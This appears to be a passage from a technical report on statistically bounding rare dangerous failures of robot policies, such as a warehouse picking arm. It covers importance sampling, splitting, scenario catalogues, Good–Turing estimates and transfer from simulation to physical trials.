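He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling both to improve learned robot policies and to measure the improvement. They trained a small network, the criticality model, to score how likely a situation was to end in failure. They then trained a specialist policy on data collected mainly from high-scoring situations. In use, a gate switches to the specialist when the score is above a threshold and otherwise keeps the original policy running.

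One of the robots was a simulated Go2, a four-legged walking robot. At each step, the simulator placed a bump or hollow in its path, chosen from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height. The simulator selected high-scoring terrain more often, and each run's weight was the product of the weights of its steps. The original policy had an estimated failure rate of 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ over 119,990 weighted runs. The combined policy's estimated rate was 59% lower, at 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ over 120,000 weighted runs.

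Plain simulation with the same number of runs would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy. The weighted test produced at least 681, since that many runs failed under the original policy but succeeded under the combined policy. Another 335 runs succeeded under the original policy but failed under the combined one. The additional failures should make the estimates more precise, but how much depends on how unequal the weights were. He and colleagues plot bootstrap intervals for the quadruped but do not list their values.

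Six rounds of retraining reduced the failure rate to 2.43 × 10⁻⁴. The rest of the improvement came from lowering the gate's threshold, which He and colleagues chose using separate runs. These are not dangerous-failure rates, because failures included getting stuck and running out of time as well as falls and hard knocks to the body. The target distribution was uniform over the terrain grid, not based on a record of where such robots walk.

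The other weighted test used a physical arm that had to put a banana on a plate. He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials of each policy from the same starting scenes:

| Policy | Estimated failure rate | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.15% | 6.22% to 16.72% |
| Further training on randomly chosen scenes | 18.05% | 9.43% to 28.25% |
| The same, with the gate | 8.53% | 4.59% to 13.12% |
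| Specialist alone | 6.05% | 1.83% to 11.93% |
| Specialist with the gate | 3.72% | 1.31% to 6.63% |

He and colleagues did not run the gated policies separately. The gate makes one decision from the first camera image, so they could work out which policy it would have chosen in each scene and use that policy's recorded result. It chose the specialist in 42 of the 50 scenes. The two gated policies differ by 4.81 percentage points, with an interval from 0.00 to 9.90, so the benefit of choosing the training scenes by risk is uncertain.

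For weighted trials, the effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of trials if all weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single weight dominates. For these 50 trials it was 12.44. Twelve ordinary trials without a failure would give an upper bound of 22%, so the bootstrap's upper limit of 6.63% looks optimistic. The lower limit may be partly justified, because the formula for effective sample size ignores which trials failed, and failures with small weights add little uncertainty. But the bootstrap only reuses the 50 observed outcomes, so it cannot account for a possible failure in a common, heavily weighted scene if no such failure occurred in the trials.

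Dietrich and colleagues' bound would be very loose for this test. Even if no weight could exceed 1, its last term alone would add 18 percentage points at 95% confidence.

An assessor should also be wary of using one criticality model to choose training scenes, control the gate and choose test scenes, as He et al. did. They present this as a convenience, but if the model gives a low score to some dangerous kind of scene, the specialist gets little training on it, the gate leaves it to the original policy, and the test seldom includes it. Using a separately built model for the test would make it less likely that the test misses the same scenes as the training and the gate. He et al. say that their results do not certify safety around people.

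### Multilevel splitting

Splitting avoids the need to design a proposal. It breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps and estimates the probability of each. For a strike, the steps could be decreasing distances between the gripper and a person's hand:

1. Run 1,000 simulated picks, and save the simulator's state whenever the gripper first comes within 30 cm of the hand.
2. Record the fraction of runs that got this far.
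3. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random noise, and record the fraction that come within 20 cm.
4. Continue to smaller distances until some runs end in a strike, then multiply all the fractions together.

If there are six levels and each has a probability of 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 independent runs at each level, the relative variance is approximately

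6 × (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.054

and its square root gives a relative error of about 23%. Splitting uses 6,000 runs to get there, while plain simulation needs about 18 million. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, instead of 10⁸.

These are ideal figures. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies splitting to communication networks, notes that the estimate is unbiased if the runs at each level are independent and identically distributed. In practice, many later runs may descend from a few early ones and resemble each other. The assessor should repeat the whole procedure several times to see how much the estimate varies, and count how many of the original 1,000 runs have descendants among the strikes.

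Splitting also needs a simulator that can save and restore its complete state, including any past images stored by the policy. The simulation must have some randomness after the restart, such as in the person's movements or the camera noise, or every copy will do the same thing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive version that handles duplicates differently. It discards the runs with the lowest scores, copies the survivors, and makes small random changes to the copies that keep them above the current level. It also sets each level from the scores observed so far instead of using levels chosen beforehand.

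Choosing the score is the main difficulty. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), an application to financial derivatives, requires that every rare event reach the top level of the score. Distance to the hand meets this requirement for strikes, but it works well only if the arm tends to approach gradually. If most strikes come from a sudden swing that starts a metre away, the early levels will favour the wrong runs. Drops are even harder to score, because a tin may slip out of an apparently firm grip without warning.

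### The cross-entropy method and driving simulators

The cross-entropy method learns a proposal distribution in rounds. In each round, the assessor simulates a batch of scenes, selects the most dangerous few percent, and fits a new distribution to them, weighting each scene to correct for how it was drawn. The assessor then draws the next batch from that distribution. Early rounds may contain no failures, so the method starts with near misses and raises the threshold for danger as the scenes get worse.

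In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to a simulated car on a stretch of motorway with five other vehicles. They learned the other drivers' behaviour from US traffic recordings. The method found proposal distributions in which these vehicles boxed in the car and those behind it drove 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

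For one driving policy, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimated failure rate of 1.98 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of 0.89 × 10⁻⁵. A plain simulation of 1.3 million runs gave 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of 0.31 × 10⁻⁵. But learning the proposal distribution took another 500,000 runs. Plain simulation could have matched the precision of the weighted estimate with about 250,000 runs, so learning the proposal used more runs than it saved. The method did better on a second policy that drove from camera images, where 20,000 runs were enough to learn the proposal. An assessor comparing the two methods should therefore count the runs used to learn the proposal.

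Shuo Feng and colleagues published further work on rare-event testing for automated vehicles in 2021 and 2023. Feng is also the corresponding author of He and colleagues' paper, which applies the approach to robots.

### Proposals that depend on the current state

The cross-entropy method usually fits a simple distribution, which may suit a starting scene but not a long sequence of events. The most dangerous disturbance depends on what the robot is doing at the time. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) therefore train a network that takes the current state as input and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance. To weight a run, they divide each disturbance's ordinary probability density by its density under the proposal, then multiply these ratios across all time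 steps.

The comparison of methods used four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten repeats. The table shows the average error relative to a reference rate and the spread between repeats.

| System | Reference rate | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | +15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
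| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | +30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | +39% ± 88% | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% |

The reference rates come from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 200 failures, which leaves a 7% error in the reference rate. The state-dependent estimate agrees with the reference to within that error, and the comparison can't show any greater accuracy. The failure rates are still 24 to 80 times higher than the picking arm's strike target per pick, and none of the four tests involved a learned policy for handling objects.

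Similar methods now reach lower rates in tests of language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ for events that arise from the randomness in a model's own outputs. They sample from a copy of the model with altered parameters. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) combines the cross-entropy method with a defensive mixture. Yang and colleagues' approach might suit a robot policy that starts each motion from random noise, but the importance weights require the probability of a particular motion, which is hard to calculate for many such policies. The method used by He and colleagues avoids this problem by weighting only the scenes and disturbances.

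### Missed failure regions

The cross-entropy method's estimate for the pendulum was badly wrong but looked reliable. The pendulum can fall left or right, and the learned proposal pushed it in only one direction. The estimate was therefore about half the true rate, yet the ten repeats differed by only about 5% because they all missed the same failures. Owen gives a simpler example with two equally likely failure regions, in which the method shifts its sampling towards one region and again estimates about half the true probability.

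The standard error cannot reveal this problem, since it reflects only the failures that the test found. The assessor can look for missed regions in several ways:

- Repeat the search from different starting points and with a different kind of surrogate, and check whether the same failures turn up.
- Plant a fault in a copy of the policy, such as a strike whenever the hand wears a blue glove, and check that the search finds it.
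- Examine every failure that comes from the ordinary share of a defensive mixture, because the targeted runs may have missed a whole group like it.

In the picking arm's test, a single strike without a hand in the bin would have a weight of 1.98, nearly a hundred times that of the other strikes. It would triple the estimate, from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. This strike may be the most useful result of the test, even though it looks like an outlier.

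Even if all these checks find nothing, a missed region can still exist, and no calculation on the same runs can rule it out. About 50,000 of the 100,000 runs come from the ordinary profile. These would miss a region with a probability of 10⁻⁶ about 95% of the time, and one with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵, six times the estimated strike rate, about 5% of the time.

### Exploding weights

Weights tend to become very unequal in long trials because each trial's weight is a product of one factor per time step. Suppose a trial has 200 time steps, and the proposal shifts the noise on one sensor by 0.1 standard deviations at each step. If this sensor has no influence on the failure, the shift only makes the weights more unequal and reduces the effective sample size to about 14% of the number of runs. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations reduces it to one 66-millionth of the number of runs.

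In one example, Owen estimates how often a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Making all ten tasks four times as long gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 runs, and one run had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 runs, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%. For the picking arm, this suggests changing the position of the hand but not the wall colour, unless there is reason to think the colour matters.

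Exploding weights are easier to detect than missed regions. The average weight over all runs should be close to 1, and an average far below 1 suggests a few very large weights have yet to appear. The assessor should also calculate the effective sample size from the failing runs alone, because only those contribute to the estimate. Fifty strikes with equal weights have an effective sample size of 50. Adding the one strike with a weight of 1.98 reduces it to 2.3, and that strike accounts for two-thirds of the estimate. These checks can still miss a large weight that is too rare to have appeared.

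A defensive mixture prevents the problem only if it applies to whole trials. He and colleagues mixed 1% uniform sampling into each biased step of the quadruped's run. This capped each step's weight at 100, but the product of the weights over a 30-step test run could still reach 10⁶⁰. They also returned to uniform sampling when the running weight fell too low, which limits how unequal the weights become. It is safer to choose either the targeted or the ordinary distribution at the start of each trial, use it throughout, and calculate the weight from the mixture of the two. If half the trials are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, however long the trial lasts.

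### A misjudged operational profile

The weights depend on p(x), so an error in the operational profile causes an error in the estimated failure rate. The checks on the weights would not detect a wrong profile, because they all assume the profile is correct.

The assessor can find out how much the profile matters without running the simulation again, by reweighting the same runs for a different distribution, as Owen describes. If a hand is in the bin during 3% of picks instead of 1%, each of the 50 strikes gets a new weight of 0.03/0.5 = 0.06, and the estimate triples as it should. This works if the new profile gives more weight to scenes that the test covered well. The assessor cannot learn much about a night shift this way if hardly any runs had dim lighting.

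Combinations of conditions need particular care because the conditions may not be independent. Suppose a hand is in the bin during 1% of picks and glare affects the camera during 1%. If the two are independent, they occur together in one pick in 10,000. But if the low sun coincides with the busiest shift, half the picks with glare might also involve a hand, which makes the combination 50 times as common. Site records can help distinguish these cases. At 2,880 picks a day, a month of logs should contain about nine such picks in the first case and about 430 in the second.

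Logs cannot establish the frequency of a combination that occurs once in ten million picks, and they contain no record of situations that have never happened at the site. If the simulator cannot represent a child climbing onto the conveyor, that scene has zero probability under both distributions, and no weighting can correct for its absence. DNV, which took part in the research on Dietrich and colleagues' method, explains in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the bound holds only if the operating distribution is appropriate, the statistical conditions are met, and the simulator resembles the real system closely enough. Only physical trials can establish that resemblance.

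## Testing by scenario

Importance sampling gives every run its own weight. An assessor can instead sort scenes into groups, test each group separately and combine the results. A *scenario class* is a set of scenes that share stated features, such as "a hand is in the workspace" or "the item weighs more than 1 kg". If every scene belongs to exactly one class, the dangerous-failure rate per pick is

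p = Σ fᵢ pᵢ, summed over all classes

where fᵢ is the fraction of picks in use that belong to class i, and pᵢ is the probability of a dangerous failure in that class.

Suppose a hand enters the picking arm's workspace in one pick in 10,000. The assessor runs 30,000 tests with a dummy hand, varying its position and speed as they vary in use, and sees no dangerous failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability in this class of scenario is about 3/30,000, or 10⁻⁴. The class therefore contributes at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per pick. These tests take 250 hours, whereas one arm in ordinary use would take 285 years to encounter 30,000 hands.

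The assessor also needs evidence for the other 99.99% of picks. If 30,000 ordinary picks are run without a dangerous failure, their contribution could still be as high as 10⁻⁴ per pick, which is 10,000 times the bound for the hand class. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁸ by testing would take 300 million picks. The arm's limited reach might rule out strikes in most of these picks, but the gripper could drop a tin during any of them.

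The assessor also has to measure the class frequencies. Suppose the frequency of one in 10,000 comes from a log of 100,000 picks that contains ten hands. If the assessor splits the 5% error equally between the frequency and the failure probability, their upper bounds are 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The product is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, more than twice the original figure.

With several classes, the bounds must share the permitted error in the same way. Ten classes with 0.5% each need a factor of ln 200, or 5.3, instead of 3.0, and a hundred classes need 7.6. If the plan requires every class to pass without a failure, a joint calculation avoids this cost. The chance that all classes pass is about e^(−Σnᵢpᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of tests in class i. This falls below 5% once Σnᵢpᵢ exceeds 3, so after a clean result the total rate is at most

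3 × the largest value of fᵢ/nᵢ

For a fixed number of tests N, this bound is lowest when the assessor divides the tests in proportion to the class frequencies. It then equals 3/N, the same as for ordinary testing, so sorting scenes into classes does not by itself reduce the number of failure-free tests needed. As with importance sampling, the reduction comes from knowing where the failure cannot happen.

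### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Many scenario-testing tools search for failures. They try a batch of scenes, keep the ones that came closest to failing, alter them and try again. This is useful to developers because each failure is something to fix, but the failures alone don't give an assessor a failure rate. Ray and Thakkar use the example of an aircraft's terrain warning. Testing might find a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain that makes the warning sound too late. That would prove the fault exists, but the certification authority would still need to know how often aircraft meet those conditions.

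If a search finds 40 strikes in 1,000 scenes, the strike rate in use may be far from 4%, because the search targeted scenes where strikes seemed likely. If it finds none, the assessor still cannot claim a rate below 0.3%, because the search may have tested only fast hands when the policy's weakness was slow ones. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) similarly warn in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* that tests favouring certain scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions about the rate of hazardous events.

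A search that finds no failures can support an upper bound on the failure rate if the assessor knows how likely the search was to try each scene. For example, if a defensive mixture draws 1,000 of its 10,000 runs from the operational profile and none fails, those 1,000 runs support a bound of 0.3%. The other 9,000 may reveal faults, but they do not lower the bound.

### ROBOGATE's boundary search

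ROBOGATE, the simulated pick-and-place suite, combines both approaches. Kim first spread 10,000 trials evenly over the range of conditions for each of two arms, a Franka with a two-fingered gripper and a UR5e with a suction gripper. The Franka's scenes varied in eight ways: the object's friction, mass, size, shape, balance and placement, the number of obstacles, and the error in the arm's joint positions.

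The second stage concentrated on conditions where success was uncertain. Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins, found the bins where the Franka succeeded in 30% to 70% of trials, and ran 10,000 more trials within the ranges those bins spanned. Every scene had at least one obstacle, and 30% of the trials used slippery objects weighing at least 0.5 kg, for which the success rate fell most steeply. All 30,000 trials took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

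Kim used the Franka results to build a model that predicts failure from the conditions. The chance that it ranks a failed trial as riskier than a successful one rose from 75.4% after the first stage to 78.0% after the second. The second version also had twice as many trials to learn from, so the improvement may not come from the choice of trials. A simpler model gives the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m kilograms:

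friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This is 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object. For a 1 kg object, Kim gives 0.62, but the equation gives 0.82.

Dangerous failures may lie away from the boundary between success and failure. At low friction, the Franka's most common failure was running out of time. At the highest friction, where it succeeded in more than 70% of trials, collisions were the most common failure, and nearly half of all its collisions happened there. A search centred on a 50% success rate could run too few trials in such conditions.

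The first stage can be used to estimate a failure rate because Kim chose its scenes with known probabilities. An assessor could reweight the trials to match a particular warehouse, as in importance sampling. The UR5e had no collisions in its 10,000 trials, which gives an upper bound on the collision rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per pick for scenes spread evenly over the tested ranges. That bound is 360 times the picking arm's strike target, and none of the scenes contained a person. The UR5e also never dropped anything, but only because the simulated suction gripper locks rigidly onto whatever it touches.

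The 68 scenarios that Kim used for learned policies cannot support a rate. They consist of 20 normal scenes, 15 edge cases, 10 adversarial scenes and 23 with randomised lighting, colours, positions or camera angles, in proportions that do not come from any workplace. The collision counts were:

| Policy | Collisions in 68 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned | 0 |
| PI0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA | 0 |
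| GR00T N1.6, base version | 8 |
| Octo-Small | 8 (14 in the appendix) |
| Octo-Base | 13 |
| SmolVLA | 66 |

These results are a good reason to reject SmolVLA for this task, but they are little evidence that the three policies without collisions are safe. Even if the scenarios had been drawn at random from a warehouse, 68 trials without a collision would give an upper bound of 4.3% on the collision rate. Those three policies also missed every grasp, so they never carried an object past an obstacle.

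### Proving that some cases are safe

Sampling is unnecessary wherever a proof or an exhaustive check can rule out failure. Ray and Thakkar call the probability of the remaining region w. If the program fails with probability p_R inside that region, its overall failure probability is w × p_R. To show that this is at most τ with 95% confidence, the assessor needs

n_R ≥ 3w/τ

failure-free tests, all drawn from inside the region. This is how a proof covering all but one input in 1,000 reduced 3 billion tests to 3 million in the earlier example. If w is already below τ, no tests are needed, because the program would meet the target even if it failed every time in the remaining region.

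Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, switches between proof and sampling. In one example, a safety monitor can fail only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of its inputs. A single call to an automated solver proves that the monitor cannot fail on the other 99.43%. The solver cannot resolve the remaining inputs, so DiSE samples there, and each test gives as much information as about 176 ordinary ones. If DiSE has neither proved nor sampled a region, it adds the region's whole probability to the margin of error. Because DiSE chooses regions based on the results so far, it also fixes the maximum number of regions beforehand and divides the permitted error by that number. On 126 small benchmark programs, DiSE found the exact rate for 59.

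A similar calculation could work for the picking arm, even though nobody can prove much about its neural network. Suppose someone is within reach during a tenth of picks, and engineers can prove from the arm's dimensions that it cannot touch anyone farther away. Demonstrating the strike target of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per pick would then take 360,000 strike-free picks with someone in reach, instead of 3.6 million ordinary ones. Engineers could also check every state of a simple interlock that allows the gripper to open only over the bin or the box. This would rule out deliberate releases elsewhere, but items could still slip from the gripper.

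The proof must hold in the real warehouse. If a technician sometimes fits a longer gripper, the assessor has to add the picks made with it to the remaining region and test them too.

### Estimating the chance of a new situation

A list of classes may omit something that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next observation will be of a type not seen before. It goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The formula is

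chance of a new type ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once.

Suppose the assessor logs 10,000 picks and sorts them into types by item, lighting and the position of any person nearby. The log contains 260 types, 40 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next pick is of a new type is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. At that rate, an arm working continuously would encounter a new type on about 12 picks a day.

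To see why this works, imagine removing one pick from the log at random. Its type would be new to the remaining 9,999 picks only if it had appeared once, and 40 of the 10,000 picks meet that condition. The next real pick should behave much like the removed one, provided that:

- the picks are independent, which is doubtful if 50 in a row come from the same bin
- future picks follow the same distribution, so a log from July may not cover the Christmas stock
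- the assessor sorts the picks correctly, by a rule that does not change to suit the result

The estimate also has a margin of error. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery through AI, gives the standard error bounds as roughly 1/√n, which for 10,000 picks is about one percentage point, more than twice the estimate. The assessor can get a tighter bound by fixing the list of types and then logging 30,000 more picks. If no new type appears, then by the rule of three, the probability that a pick is of an unlisted type is below 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence.

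An assessor who keeps testing until new types of failure stop appearing needs a bound that remains valid whenever testing stops. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) provide one for new types of failure in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method uses a score like the one for sequential tests, but averages over many starting points so that the many new types found early on do not hold the score back. They tried it on records of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. The chance of a new failure type started at about 15%, and showing that it had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Using an automated judge with spot checks cut the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

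New situations are not necessarily dangerous, but if the assessor assumes the policy fails dangerously in all of them, the 0.4% of picks with new types adds 0.4% to the failure bound, which is 4,800 times the strike target. The 40 types seen once are the closest available substitute for unseen ones. If the policy handled all 40 safely, a rough upper bound on its failure probability in unfamiliar situations is 3/40. Multiplying by 40/10,000 gives 3/10,000, the same bound the assessor would get by counting 10,000 clean picks and ignoring the types. The Good–Turing estimate can show that a catalogue is incomplete, but it does not reduce the testing needed to rule out a rare dangerous failure. Li and colleagues add that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from an event that is too rare to detect and has unlimited consequences.

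### Scenario catalogues for automated vehicles

Regulators of automated vehicles have used scenario lists for longer than robot makers have. ISO 34502, an international standard, offers guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation, but BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* limits its scope to motorways and similar restricted-access roads. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), divide scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), by the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM, explains that the rules require about ten core scenarios and that the manufacturer must generate others to cover what is reasonably foreseeable.

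On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs reports that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. Under draft guidance, assessors may vary the manufacturer's scenarios to check that its evidence is representative, and may choose conditions at the edge of the permitted domain or outside it.

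Manufacturers are largely left to justify the number of tests themselves. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on tests of the fall-back response, which is what happens when the system can no longer drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the manufacturer would explain its choice of scenarios and justify how many it used. The proposal dropped references to statistical methods for setting the sample size. Dropping them may be sensible for a varied set of vehicles, but a justification without a sample-size calculation would not support a stated failure rate.

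DGITM makes a more modest case for catalogues. If a manufacturer has overlooked a scenario on the regulator's list, the regulator has reason to suspect other omissions. Passing every scenario on the list does not demonstrate safety, and treating it as if it did would make the regulator responsible for choosing the right scenarios. A catalogue also makes tests repeatable and includes situations that seldom appear in logs, such as a child on a conveyor.

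DGITM suggests that manufacturers identify the most extreme scenes in each family, assuming that a system that handles those will handle milder ones. That may be reasonable for braking distance, but it is risky for a learned policy. An arm might stop for a fast hand but fail to detect a slow one. Similarly, in Kim's results, better grip made the Franka's task easier but made collisions the most common kind of failure.

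### Coverage depends on the description

The French approach generates scenarios by describing a scene along several axes and combining the values. An assessor could do the same for people near the picking arm. Four standing positions, three body parts, three speeds, five kinds of item, three lighting levels and three levels of bin filling give 1,620 classes. One arm would need 46 years to run 30,000 tests in each class. Adding four glove colours would give 6,480 classes, and the assessor could not tell from the original classes that gloves were missing.

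Any claim to have covered 95% of situations therefore depends on how the tester sorts situations into types. For the same data, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new type is zero if every pick counts as the same type and 100% if every camera image counts as its own type.

This effect can be large. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving, about 1,100 hours, into classes. One partial description produced 175 observed classes, while the full description left 3,702 possible classes unseen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) found the same problem in data from wearable motion sensors. Adding sensor tilt and movement intensity to the description increased the number of observed states from 14 to 78. Under a still finer description, about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples.

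In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) calculated how much data a scenario catalogue needs. They used a neural network to sort three-second scenes from German motorways into categories, then estimated how many scenes they would need to be 95% confident of including every known category and one unknown category of a given frequency.

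| Categories | Scenes needed, unknown category in 1 of 1,000 scenes | Scenes needed, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The rule of three gives 3,000 and 300,000 scenes for the unknown category alone. The finer catalogues need far more than 3,000 because some of their known categories are rarer than one in 1,000. The training set had 9,841 scenes, enough only for the 64-category catalogue at the easier level. Roßberg and colleagues also balanced the data to make staying in lane, moving left and moving right about equally common, so the category frequencies do not describe ordinary traffic.

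More data of the same kind may not reveal which scenarios a catalogue is missing. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes covering everything in the recorded data from covering everything in the operating domain. A catalogue can cover the recorded data well even if the recordings omit some road users' movements. People with different experience can help find such gaps. When DGITM asked specialists to propose scenarios at a seminar in September 2024, they suggested some that were not on the existing lists.

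Gaps in the catalogue weaken a bound on the failure rate less than they weaken a coverage claim. If the assessor draws the scenes within each class at the frequencies found in use, gloves will appear in the tests as often as they do at work, whether or not the catalogue mentions them. This protection disappears if engineers repeat one representative scene for each class, because thirty thousand tests with the same bare dummy hand provide no evidence about a gloved one.

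## Carrying simulated results over to the physical robot

A thousand processors could simulate 30 million picks in about ten days. If none contained a dangerous failure, the 95% upper confidence bound would be 10⁻⁷ per pick, well below the picking arm's strike target of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. But that bound applies only to the policy's failure rate in the simulator. All 30 million picks would share one model of friction, one model of the cameras and one set of rules for how people move. If errors in these prevent strikes in simulation that would happen on the physical robot, simulating another 30 million picks will not reveal those strikes.

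In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) derive failure bounds from simulated trials under two assumptions. The trials must be independent, which is easy to arrange on a computer, and the simulator must reproduce exactly how the robot and its surroundings behave, including their randomness. They acknowledge that neither assumption will ever hold exactly.

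### Gaps that can hide a dangerous failure

**Contact forces** change abruptly when two surfaces meet or part. Abuelsamen cites a comparison of simulators which concluded that every existing way of calculating contact sacrifices some accuracy, robustness or speed. In simulation, touching bodies often sink slightly into each other, and the softer the contact is set, the deeper they sink. This setting matters for strikes because the assessor defines them by force. In a simple elastic collision, the peak force is proportional to the square root of the stiffness. If the simulated hand has a quarter of the real stiffness, the peak force is halved, and a strike at 1.5 times the ISO limit looks harmless because it is simulated at 0.75 times the limit.

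A simulation can miss drops if its friction values are wrong. A gripper that squeezes a 2 kg tin from two sides, with 30 newtons on each side, can hold it only if the coefficient of friction is at least 0.33. If every simulated tin has a coefficient of 0.5, but condensation lowers it to 0.3 on one real tin in 10,000, the physical arm will drop tins that never fall in simulation.

**Sensor faults** appear in a simulator only if someone has programmed them. Engineers routinely add random noise to simulated images, but they may not think of a smeared lens or a camera that keeps sending the same frame.

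Timing errors make the arm act on old information. Gao and colleagues point out that a sensible target can become outdated while the robot is still sensing and computing. If the physical system takes 0.1 seconds longer to respond than the simulated one, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels another 10 cm before responding.

Human behaviour is probably the hardest part to model. Simulated packers follow rules or recorded movements, but a real packer may lunge for a falling jar, or may start reaching in front of the arm after learning over several weeks that it usually stops. Recordings made before the arm arrived cannot include that habit.

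### The simplest transfer argument

Suppose the assessor draws a scene from the operational profile and runs it both on the physical robot and in the simulator. This is a *paired trial*. If the physical robot fails dangerously, the simulated robot either fails too or appears safe. The first case cannot be more common than simulated failures in general, so

physical failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + missed-failure rate

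where the missed-failure rate is the probability that the simulation shows a safe trial and the physical robot fails dangerously.

The assessor can bound the missed-failure rate with paired trials. If 300 such trials contain no missed failure, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. The next table adds this 1% to a simulated bound of 10⁻⁷ per pick.

| Paired trials with no missed failure | Bound on missed failures | Bound on physical failures |
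|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.00001% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10001% |
| 3.6 million | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 30 million | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

(Splitting the 5% error equally between the two terms would raise these bounds by about a quarter.)

With 300 pairs, the simulated bound adds almost nothing, because 300 physical trials with no dangerous failures would give the same 1% bound without a simulator.

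Pairing helps when physical failures occur and the simulator predicts them. If five of the 300 physical trials fail, the direct bound is 3.5%. If the simulator predicted all five, and its own failure rate over a very large number of runs is 1.7%, the transfer argument gives a bound of 2.7%. This improvement is useful for missed grasps, but five strikes in 300 trials would rule out the policy with either bound.

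### Prediction-powered inference

The transfer argument ignores false alarms, in which the simulated robot fails and the physical one does not. *Prediction-powered inference* counts both kinds of disagreement, so that they can offset each other:

1. Draw many scenes from the operational profile and simulate them all.
2. Choose a small number of the scenes at random and run them on the physical robot as well.
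3. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated result from the physical one.
4. Add the average difference to the average simulated result.

Suppose the arm fails its task in 4% of 10,000 simulated picks. In 200 pairs, the physical arm fails 14 times and the simulated arm 10 times, so the average difference is 4/200, or 2 percentage points. Adding this to the simulated rate gives a corrected estimate of 6%. This estimate is right on average no matter how poor the simulator is, as long as the pairs are a random sample of the scenes.

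A poor simulator does make the estimate less precise. With n pairs and N further simulations, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(variance of the differences)/n + (variance of the simulated results)/N

Running more simulations shrinks only the second term, so the method beats physical testing alone only if the differences vary less than the physical results do.

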